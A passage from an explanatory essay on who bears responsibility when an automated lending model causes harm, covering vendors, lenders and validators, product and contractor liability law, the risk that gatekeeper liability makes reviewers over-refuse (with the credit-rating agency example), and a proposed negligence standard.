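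It seems fairer to divide responsibility according to what each party knew and could have changed. In the fruit picker's case, the vendor is responsible for the rule that halves seasonal pay and for not disclosing it. The lender chose the model and should have tested it on its own customers. A validator who saw the rule and did not object shares responsibility. So does the underwriter if the bank statements were on the screen, but not if the lender showed only the model's figure and allowed two minutes per file.

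The law often divides responsibility differently. A US lender answers to the applicant for its decision, and its contract with a vendor may limit what it can recover from that vendor. From 9 December 2026 a new EU directive extends strict product liability to software, but only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it does not cover a wrongly refused loan. Under a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, a US defence contractor is generally not liable for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. This encourages contractors to disclose faults they know about but gives them little reason to look for others.

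### Making gatekeepers liable

If a gatekeeper had to pay for harm from the systems it approved, it would have a strong reason to test them carefully, but it might also refuse too many. In the earlier invented example, a bad system does 50 units of harm and a good one does 10 units of good. If a system still has a 5% chance of being bad after a thorough review, approving it brings an expected net benefit of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7 units, so the gatekeeper should approve it. But a gatekeeper that pays for the harm and receives none of the benefit would lose 2.5 units on average by approving the system and nothing by refusing it.

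Credit-rating agencies reacted in much this way when the US Congress increased their liability in 2010. One change exposed them to lawsuits over ratings quoted in the official documents for a bond sale. The agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings, part of the bond market stalled, and within days the Securities and Exchange Commission allowed sales to go ahead without the ratings. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that the agencies then gave companies lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and that their downgrades became less informative to investors. Other reforms took effect at the same time, so liability may not explain all of this, but defensive review would produce this pattern.

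A negligence rule would be safer. The gatekeeper would be liable only if it skipped a check that a competent reviewer would have made, such as breaking down errors by type of work. Reviewers might then run only the expected tests, so the list of those tests would need regular revision. Hiding a bad result should carry a heavier penalty than missing one. An official who leaves unwelcome legal advice in draft, as happened with Robodebt, deserves more blame than one who makes a mistake.

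The lender and the vendor should pay for most of the harm a model causes, because they profit from it and can change it. A validator employed by the lender could rarely afford to compensate thousands of applicants. She would be more likely to refuse a bad model if the law protected her from dismissal, and would approve a good one more readily if she knew that an honest, well-documented mistake would not ruin her.
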